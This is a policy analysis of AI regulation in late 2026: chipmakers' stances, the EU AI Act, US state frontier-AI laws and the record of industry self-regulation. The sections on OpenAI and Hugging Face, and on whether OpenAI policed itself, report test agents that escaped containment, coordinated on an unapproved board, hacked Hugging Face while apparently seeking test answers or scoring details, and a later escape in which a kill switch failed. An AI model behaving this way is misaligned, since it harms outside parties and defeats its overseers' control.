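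### Intel and the others

Intel signed the open-weights letter. It has received more government support than most of its rivals, since the federal government took a stake of about 10% in it in August 2025. Broadcom, Qualcomm, Arm and TSMC are not on the letter's August list, and none is known to have taken a public position in the 2026 debate on rules for AI models. The table omits them because their absence from the list could mean disagreement, caution or a lack of interest.

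| Company | Subject | Position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | AI models | Open models could certify themselves; regulatory frameworks may help | July 2026 | Herrera |
| AMD | AI models | Against early restrictions on open weights | By August 2026 | Microsoft |
| AMD | Chips | For controls on the most advanced chips, against a ban on exports to China | September 2025 | Axios |
| AMD | Public support | For help with factories, energy and talent | May 2025 | Su |
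| Nvidia | AI models | Against early restrictions on open weights | July 2026 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia | AI models | Signed the voluntary Joint Commitment | September 2026 | Duball |
| Nvidia | Chips | Will comply with government policy; wants the world to build on American technology | December 2026 | Huang |
| Nvidia | Public support | For wider access to computing for start-ups and researchers | July 2026 | Nvidia |
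| Intel | AI models | Against early restrictions on open weights | By August 2026 | Microsoft |

### Do chipmakers want light rules because they sell more chips?

Suspicion of AMD's motives is natural because the company earns more when its customers build more. In July, Su forecast that the market for the kinds of chips AMD makes would reach $2 trillion a year by 2030. If a government slowed AI development, the market could fall short of that forecast.

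AMD's deal with OpenAI ties both companies more closely to expansion. They announced it on 6 October 2025, a year to the day before Su spoke in Taipei. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages, as it installs more chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

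At the trillion-dollar value AMD reached in September 2026, the full 160 million shares would be worth nearly $100 billion. A rule that delayed OpenAI's data centres would hurt both companies by delaying AMD's sales and OpenAI's shares. AMD's other shareholders gain only if the business OpenAI brings is worth more than the stake they give up, which gives AMD another reason to want the data centres built.

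But "rules" is too broad a word for working out what AMD would lose. The likely effects on its sales differ a great deal:

| Rule | Likely effect on a chipmaker's sales |
|---|---|
| Outside audits of a developer's safety controls | Very little |
| More safety tests before a release | Some extra demand, because tests run on accelerators; less if delays put off customers |
| A cap on the computing used to train a model | Lower sales to the largest developers |
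| A ban on open-weight models | Fewer customers outside the largest developers |
| A ban on sales to China | A lost market, though other buyers may take the chips during a shortage |
| Location checks | Some engineering cost; perhaps faster export licences |

A ban on open models would deprive Nvidia and AMD of thousands of smaller customers with less bargaining power. A hospital that uses a closed model pays the developer, which decides what chips to run it on, and some of the biggest developers design their own. If the hospital downloads an open model instead, it has to buy or rent accelerators itself. AMD has a further reason to like open models, because customers who choose their own hardware can leave Nvidia. The letter openly predicts more competition in chips.

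Self-interest predicts the chipmakers' record fairly well. Nvidia agreed to audits, which were a small burden for it. Nvidia and AMD both defended open models, both sell to China when they can, and neither has asked for a limit on computing. Both want public money or public help for the industry, so a general dislike of government can't explain their positions.

Su supports export controls on the most advanced chips, even though they block some of AMD's sales. The chip shortage reduces that loss, because while demand exceeds supply, AMD can sell to American buyers the chips it may not sell to China. Similarly, a rule that deterred a few buyers would mostly shorten the waiting list. But AMD now plans three to five years ahead and is adding capacity that it will have to fill, so it can't assume the shortage will last.

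The objection to location checks is also odd financially. Three security companies told Congress that better verification could speed up export approvals and lead to larger orders, according to Sputnik. These companies sell location technology and would benefit too, but their argument is plausible. The association's members apparently feared losing exports more than they hoped to gain licences.

The AI developers are the best evidence that financial interest alone doesn't determine a company's position on rules. OpenAI stands to receive a tenth of AMD for building quickly, yet Sam Altman called in September for a slower pace and a federal safety framework. Anthropic is buying up to a million accelerators, on the estimate above, yet Amodei wants both a slowdown and a ban on chip sales to China. A critic can answer that a ban mainly hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and that rules suit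 companies already in the lead. Incentives can therefore be made to explain support for rules as easily as opposition to them, which is a good reason not to rely on incentives alone.

Chipmakers' business interests probably help explain which rules they fight. They say a great deal about exports and open models, where they could lose customers, and very little about how developers should test frontier models. Su may sincerely believe that cooperation will keep AI safe, but she also has less at stake in the question than the companies that would have to do the testing.

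### How typical was Su's remark?

A week before Su spoke in Taipei, Huang told reporters at the White House that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball. Su's answers in Taipei were almost the same, though slightly more cautious. Su and Huang head the two leading suppliers of AI accelerators, and neither asked for a law on AI models.

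That small sample leaves out most of the chip industry and may reflect the mood around the White House summit. Su's remark was less typical of the wider AI industry, whose two most prominent developers were asking for federal action.

Su has been more willing than Huang to say that controls on chips are right in themselves. Huang has usually talked about complying with them, but the smuggling scandal moved him closer to the government. After investigators had spent months tracing where Nvidia's chips had gone, he wrote in his December statement that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", and that the effort needed industry and government "working in partnership". Neither he nor Su is known to have said the same about the safety of AI models.

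## Laws that already bind AI developers

After quoting Su on cooperation, Stan added that "Europe did not wait for an ecosystem." Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models and fine the companies that make them. California has had a law on frontier models since January. Both laws bind several of AMD's biggest customers but barely apply to AMD.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

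The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The rules apply to a model's "provider", the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. They apply even if the provider has its headquarters outside the EU or offers the model as a free download.

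According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a low threshold, since reaching it would cost about $140,000 if an accelerator does 400 trillion calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

Every provider has to:

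- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training material
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

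The safety duties begin at 10^25 calculations, which would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. Above that level, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to *Article 55* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. Open-source developers are not exempt at this level.

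### From a letter to a recall

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and is the only body that can enforce them against general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to escalate.

The office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for access to the source code. Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to get into these models, but the EU can require the developer to provide access.

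The Commission can tell a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for open weights that people have already downloaded.

A provider can also offer to fix a systemic risk itself. *Article 93* then allows the European Commission to make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment also made promises, but no authority can make those promises binding.

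A provider can be fined if it breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any provider with turnover above €500 million.

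| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

A small company therefore risks a larger share of its income than a large one does, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. The Commission must also show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

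Fines of this size could deter the developer from skipping a final safety check to save $30 million. If its turnover were $10 billion, it could be fined up to $300 million, so a one-in-ten chance of the full fine would, on average, equal the saving. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the Commission would first have to prove that skipping the check broke the law.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

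By early December 2026, the EU's AI Office had publicly used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

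The Commission soon toughened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall their models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention because their agents hacked outside organisations in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Nobody has reported what was missing. Even so, this is a fair test of voluntary cooperation, since two companies that say they want outside scrutiny gave a regulator less than it thought it needed.

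In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

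The investigations may run into a gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over testing, and both hacks happened during tests. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. But that duty applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, so the lawyers' objection is serious. It would be much weaker if the model under test was already on the market.

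Stan wrote that the Commission can demand evaluations before a model reaches the market. Article 92 does not state this, and the dispute over testing shows how uncertain it is. If the lawyers are right, Europe's law is weakest in regulating what happens inside the laboratory, where Amodei and Altman see much of the danger.

The AI Office is also small. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one person for each company that received a request. But the office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Three European non-profits complained in November that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves,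 and they want the EU to be able to check those claims.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others, and the Commission and a board of national representatives approved it. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

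Companies must obey the law whether or not they choose to sign the code. A company that signs can point to the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

For example, the code turns the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into specific deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories know how quickly the regulator expects a report, and officials can check whether it arrived on time.

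The arrangement is closest to co-regulation, although independent experts rather than industry did the drafting. British television advertising is regulated in a similar way, with Ofcom backing the industry's code.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list, though both signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. AMD is not on the list either. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and so does Nvidia for any general-purpose model it offers in the EU.

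### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on the safety of frontier AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California law requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer cannot quietly drop its framework, because it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Until it publishes the change, the state can penalise it for breaking the existing framework.

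New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. The trade news site The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties apply to | Models above 10^25 calculations, or that the Commission designates | Models above 10^26, from developers with revenue over $500 million | Models above 10^26, from developers with revenue over $500 million |
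| Must publish | Summary of training material | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework |
| Outside audit | No annual audit, but the Commission can order an evaluation | None, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | None |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
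| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two state laws. But *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The Joint Commitment's signatories have promised outside evaluation without a date, and the Illinois law will set one for those it covers.

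The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would not stop a manager from skipping a check to save $30 million. The state laws rely more on publicity. Journalists, customers and employees can read a company's framework and notice when the company ignores it, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

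Su wanted companies to learn from one another, and SB 53 may help with that. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports without naming the companies. Developers may be more willing to report their mistakes on those terms than to describe them directly to competitors.

### Congress

In early December 2026, the United States had no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. Duball called the Joint Commitment a stopgap for such a law. Federal export controls bind AMD and Nvidia but do not specify how developers must test their models.

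Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, introduced a bill on 24 September, five days before the White House summit. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, a four-month violation would cost about $30 million, far more than any known state penalty for a single breach. The article dates the EU's first requests about a week late, so its figures deserve some caution.

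Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Bills that have not passed when the new members take their seats in January 2027 will expire, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. A federal law is now more likely than it was when Su spoke, but Trump could veto it. Overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers, which would probably require a great many Republican votes.

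### Is AMD a covered developer?

Selling the chips used to train a model does not make AMD its provider. If OpenAI trains a model on AMD's accelerators, OpenAI has to test it, report incidents and pay any fine. This is true even when AMD helps design the whole computer system, as it does for its largest customers.

AMD also releases its own AI models, mostly to show what its chips can do. In March 2025 it published Instella-3B, a language model with about 3.1 billion parameters, trained on about 4.15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so Instella took about 7.7 × 10^22 calculations, or about three quarters of the EU's lowest threshold. The EU's safety duties start at about 130 times that amount, and California's at about 1,300 times.

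A somewhat larger model could make AMD an ordinary provider in the EU, which would require it to write documentation and a copyright policy. AMD also adapts other companies' models to its chips. Under the Commission's guidelines, this would make it a provider only if the changes used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is very unlikely for this kind of work.

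It is less clear whether these laws cover World Labs. Its first product, Marble, turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes, which the Commission's list of language, images and video does not clearly include. The list is only a guide, and a sufficiently general model could still count. No public figure for Marble's training is known. On the assumptions above, reaching California's threshold would cost about $140 million, which is a lot for a young start-up but not for AMD.

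AMD's purchase of World Labs would also affect whether World Labs meets California's revenue threshold. The state adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and AMD's was about $34.6 billion in 2025. If World Labs trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the law's main duties would therefore apply even if World Labs had almost no revenue of its own. In the EU, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion if AMD were the provider. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover but doesn't make clear whether a parent company's sales would count if World Labs remained the provider.

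Based on public information, AMD is not a covered frontier developer under any of these laws and would become one only if it trained much larger models.

### The case against binding rules

Opponents of these laws complain first about cost, because a rule that takes ten lawyers to follow hurts a start-up more than it hurts Google. That is a reasonable objection to the EU's lower threshold, which a company can cross for the price of one engineer's salary, though the duties at that level are mostly documentation. The objection is a poor one for the American state laws, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write down its safety plans and report its accidents.

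AI also changes faster than legislation. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations was exceptional when the EU wrote its law, and by 2026 many developers could afford one. To allow for such changes, the EU requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes, and the states let each developer write its own framework. But a law that lets companies choose their own standards can end up enforcing weak ones. Rules about reporting stay useful longer than rules about methods, because officials will want to know about an escaped model however its developer built it.

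Developers also have to follow different laws in different places. If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 that its model had attacked a hospital's computers, and the incident was reportable under all three sets of rules, it would have to report to New York by 4 March, to the EU no later than 6 March if it followed the code, and to California by 16 March. This is a nuisance, but one team can prepare a single report by the earliest deadline and send it to all three. The problem would grow if twenty more states passed laws that contradicted one another.

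Congress could end the patchwork of state laws by replacing them with a national one. So far its attempts have mostly been to block state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such ban from a budget bill. Overriding state laws without replacing them would end the patchwork, but it would also remove most of the rules.

The last objection is that strict rules help rivals abroad. The EU's law applies to any provider that offers a model there, and companies in Asia received the Commission's requests too, so a Chinese developer gets no formal advantage in Europe. But a company with no staff or property within reach is harder to fine, especially if it gives its model away. Developers may also release models later in Europe, or not at all, which hurts European customers.

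How much a law slows a developer depends on what it requires. Publishing a framework and reporting an accident take a few people a few weeks, and most of that work can be done while training continues. A duty to stop training at a certain danger level would delay a developer far longer, but none of these laws contains one. Fear of losing to China is a better argument against such a duty than against the laws now in force.

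## How well industries police themselves

On 21 September 2026, fifteen days before Su spoke in Taipei, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, told employers and union officials in Madrid that self-regulation does not work ("La autorregulación no funciona"). According to Reuters' *Spanish PM Sanchez says AI industry cannot be self-regulated* (2026), he meant regulation by the people who control the technology. The Next Web's headline would later attribute to Su the idea he rejected.

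Sánchez also doubted those people's motives. He said recent statements by leading figures made it hard to know what was true, and suggested that they may be partly trying to attract investors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Spain’s prime minister thinks the AI industry’s safety warnings are partly a fundraising strategy*). He named nobody, but Amodei had published his call for slower development nine days earlier. The suspicion is fair up to a point, since an executive who warns that AI could take over the internet is also advertising how powerful it is. But Amodei and Altman were asking to slow the growth that investors were paying for, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, so the warnings could be true even if they also helped raise money.

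Sánchez's case against self-regulation relied on an anecdote about William Vanderbilt, a nineteenth-century American railway owner who told a reporter he cared about his stockholders and not the public. Researchers have found better evidence in two American industries that promised to supervise themselves after a disaster.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

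The codes covered how a company should organise itself, but not how much pollution it should cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require an outside check and had never expelled a member for falling short.

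King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they estimated was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

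Companies that joined Responsible Care already polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. In a stricter analysis, which depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox found no sign that membership improved companies' performance, though the study doesn't show that it caused harm. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement even if non-members had improved as much or more.

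King and Lenox blamed opportunism. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a badge that makes it look like everyone else, and once the badge reduces public pressure, the company has less reason to clean up. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

In 2002 an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes, and that members now had a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study is therefore evidence about the first version of Responsible Care, which went more than a decade without outside checks.

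### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The operators of American nuclear plants did better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews. He described appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and he gave INPO much of the credit.

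The book's title refers to the operators' belief that a disaster at one plant would badly hurt all of them. Part of that harm would be financial under American law. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator in the country to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each reactor it runs. A company with ten reactors could owe over $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a good reason to check how that plant is doing.

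INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. Once a year the chief executives meet privately and see a ranking of the best and worst performers, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A bad rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. If these measures fail, INPO can go to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had done so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

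Unlike King and Lenox, he could not compare members with non-members, because every operator joined INPO. The accident also brought more regulation and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, and these could account for some of the improvement.

*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, was much more critical of the regulator. It concluded after a two-year investigation that the commission had let significant safety problems persist for nearly twenty years. INPO may therefore deserve more of the credit than the regulator, or the plants may have been less safe than their admirers thought. Either way, INPO never had to work without a regulator, so its success doesn't show that an industry can do without one.

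### What the chemical industry lacked

Chemical companies also suffered for one another's accidents, so they created Responsible Care. But the damage was mostly to their reputation, and a company could share in a better reputation without doing any of the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this free riding. A nuclear operator that tried it would have faced inspectors from other companies, embarrassment in front of its peers and, eventually, a regulator.

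The nuclear operators also had an easier task. There were fewer of them, and because regulation limited the competition between them, a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run a safer plant. Chemical companies competed with each other, and antitrust law limited the penalties their association could impose.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later identified three features that effective programmes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, impartial checks (often by third parties), and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. INPO fits this description well. But because it had all three, its record doesn't show which mattered most, or whether an industry could manage with only one or two.

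### The promises of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. A year later, 16 companies had signed, including Nvidia but not AMD. The commitments included testing, sharing information about risks, and protecting models' parameters from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had kept the eight commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

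The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple, which had joined last, scored 13%.

The companies scored lowest on showing that they protected their models' parameters, with 11 of the 16 getting zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each got at most two thirds of the marks, so the average can't exceed about 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

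The results for information sharing bear most directly on Su's proposal:

| What the company showed | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It had joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shared information about risks | 7 |
| It shared non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company had joined a forum, but fewer than half could show that members told one another about dangers. An "ecosystem" that works together could easily end up the same way, with every company taking part but little evidence that they share such information.

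A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. High scores can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for a suitable step even when the company was also doing something that contradicted it. OpenAI had the best score for its conduct up to December 2024, but nineteen months later it lost control of hundreds of AI agents.

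In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on a wider range of safety practices and gave none of them better than a C+.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models, running as agents, got past the controls and began coordinating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems.

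Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, but it may have meant its own customers' data.

The agents that harmed Hugging Face seem to have had a mundane goal and no hostility towards the company. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, while METR, a non-profit evaluator, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring it.

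In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Eight days later it published a technical report and said it was introducing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

Another model escaped containment in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. In response, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). TechSpot covered the pause under the headline *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also says a central system can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order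 to halt.

### Did OpenAI police itself?

The case that AI companies can police themselves is stronger than Sánchez would allow. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for eleven days in the middle of a race, although no federal law required it to. It also seems to have become quicker to stop, since the first pause came about five weeks after a serious attack on another company, while the second followed a more limited escape. OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong and let outsiders examine part of it, which is more than a company that cared only about its position in the race would have done.

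But OpenAI made most of these changes after its controls had failed, and the first failure had already harmed another company. The new measures announced in August did not prevent the escape in September. A cautious developer would also make an emergency stop among the first things it tested, but OpenAI did not find out that its own didn't work until it needed it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27. Many of the others may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have had a sensible rule for deciding which to publish. Still, investigators with subpoena power learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

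The outside investigation had limits too. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But it wants future investigators to have much more access, with complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models again to see whether they repeat the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

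A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents. An airline cannot limit the board's investigators to six days or choose which part of the flight they examine. Even if OpenAI set its limits for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, a company under investigation is badly placed to judge how much investigation is enough.

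### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, when the company already faced the class action. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

California based the claims that Xinhua describes on its rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than on SB 53, its much newer law on frontier models. The unfair competition rules forbid businesses to mislead people, much as the FTC's rules do, so the state can use OpenAI's public statements about safety against the company. The public nuisance rules deal with harm to rights that a whole community shares, and lawyers have used them against polluters.

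The two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, each face a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI did not make public, the maximum total would start at about $265,000, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The total would be far larger if the court also counted every misleading statement that reached a consumer. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's request for a court order, which could let a judge supervise how it tests its models. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

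OpenAI answered that it was working on the problem and that the state had singled it out for something that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may work as a legal defence, but it is a poor argument for self-regulation, because if every major lab has the same problem, none has yet found controls that reliably work.

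### Su's proposal and the two older cases

Su asked companies to work together and learn from one another. Responsible Care, the chemical association's programme, already did a lot of this. Spreading good practice was one of its main aims, and the association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss their problems. King and Lenox still found no evidence that members cleaned up faster than companies that didn't join.

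Sharing may achieve more in AI. A factory's pollution mostly hurts its neighbours, so the owner may have little interest in learning how to reduce it. But OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own computers, and any developer would want to know how to prevent that even if nobody was watching. So Su's approach should work better for faults that hurt the company itself than for faults that mostly hurt other people.

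The comparison with the older cases looks like this:

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for one another's accidents | In reputation | In reputation and money | In reputation, and perhaps in new laws |
| Companies compete for customers | Yes | Very little | Yes, fiercely |
| Peers inspect one another | No | Yes | No, though some companies admit outside evaluators |
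| A member that falls short suffers for it | Expulsion was possible but never used | Poor ranking, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | No penalty under the Joint Commitment |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | Yes | In the EU and some American states |

AI companies meet the first condition only in part. An accident at one makes people more suspicious of all of them, but it can also send customers to a competitor. After the Hugging Face attack, a bank that had been using OpenAI's models might well have switched to Google's. Nuclear operators did not stand to gain customers from one another's accidents. If the six signatories of the Joint Commitment had to share the cost of one another's accidents, Google would have a much stronger reason to ask how OpenAI tests its agents.

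Peer inspection would be harder to copy. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn a great deal about building better models, so OpenAI would be foolish to allow it without strict safeguards. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but under the Joint Commitment each company chooses its own evaluator and doesn't have to publish the findings.

Su did welcome a role for the government, but the Super Intelligence Force she reportedly praised cannot punish anyone. AI companies already have several regulators that could serve as Rees's gorilla. The EU's AI Office can fine them, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating two of them, and California has taken one to court. But none of these regulators backs an industry body the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO, because AI companies have no body that inspects its members and could report a bad one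 to a regulator.

The Joint Commitment's signatories could create a body like INPO at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. They would have to let it inspect their laboratories and allow it to report its findings to a regulator, as INPO did with two of its members. The published terms do not commit them to this, and Su did not go that far in Taipei.
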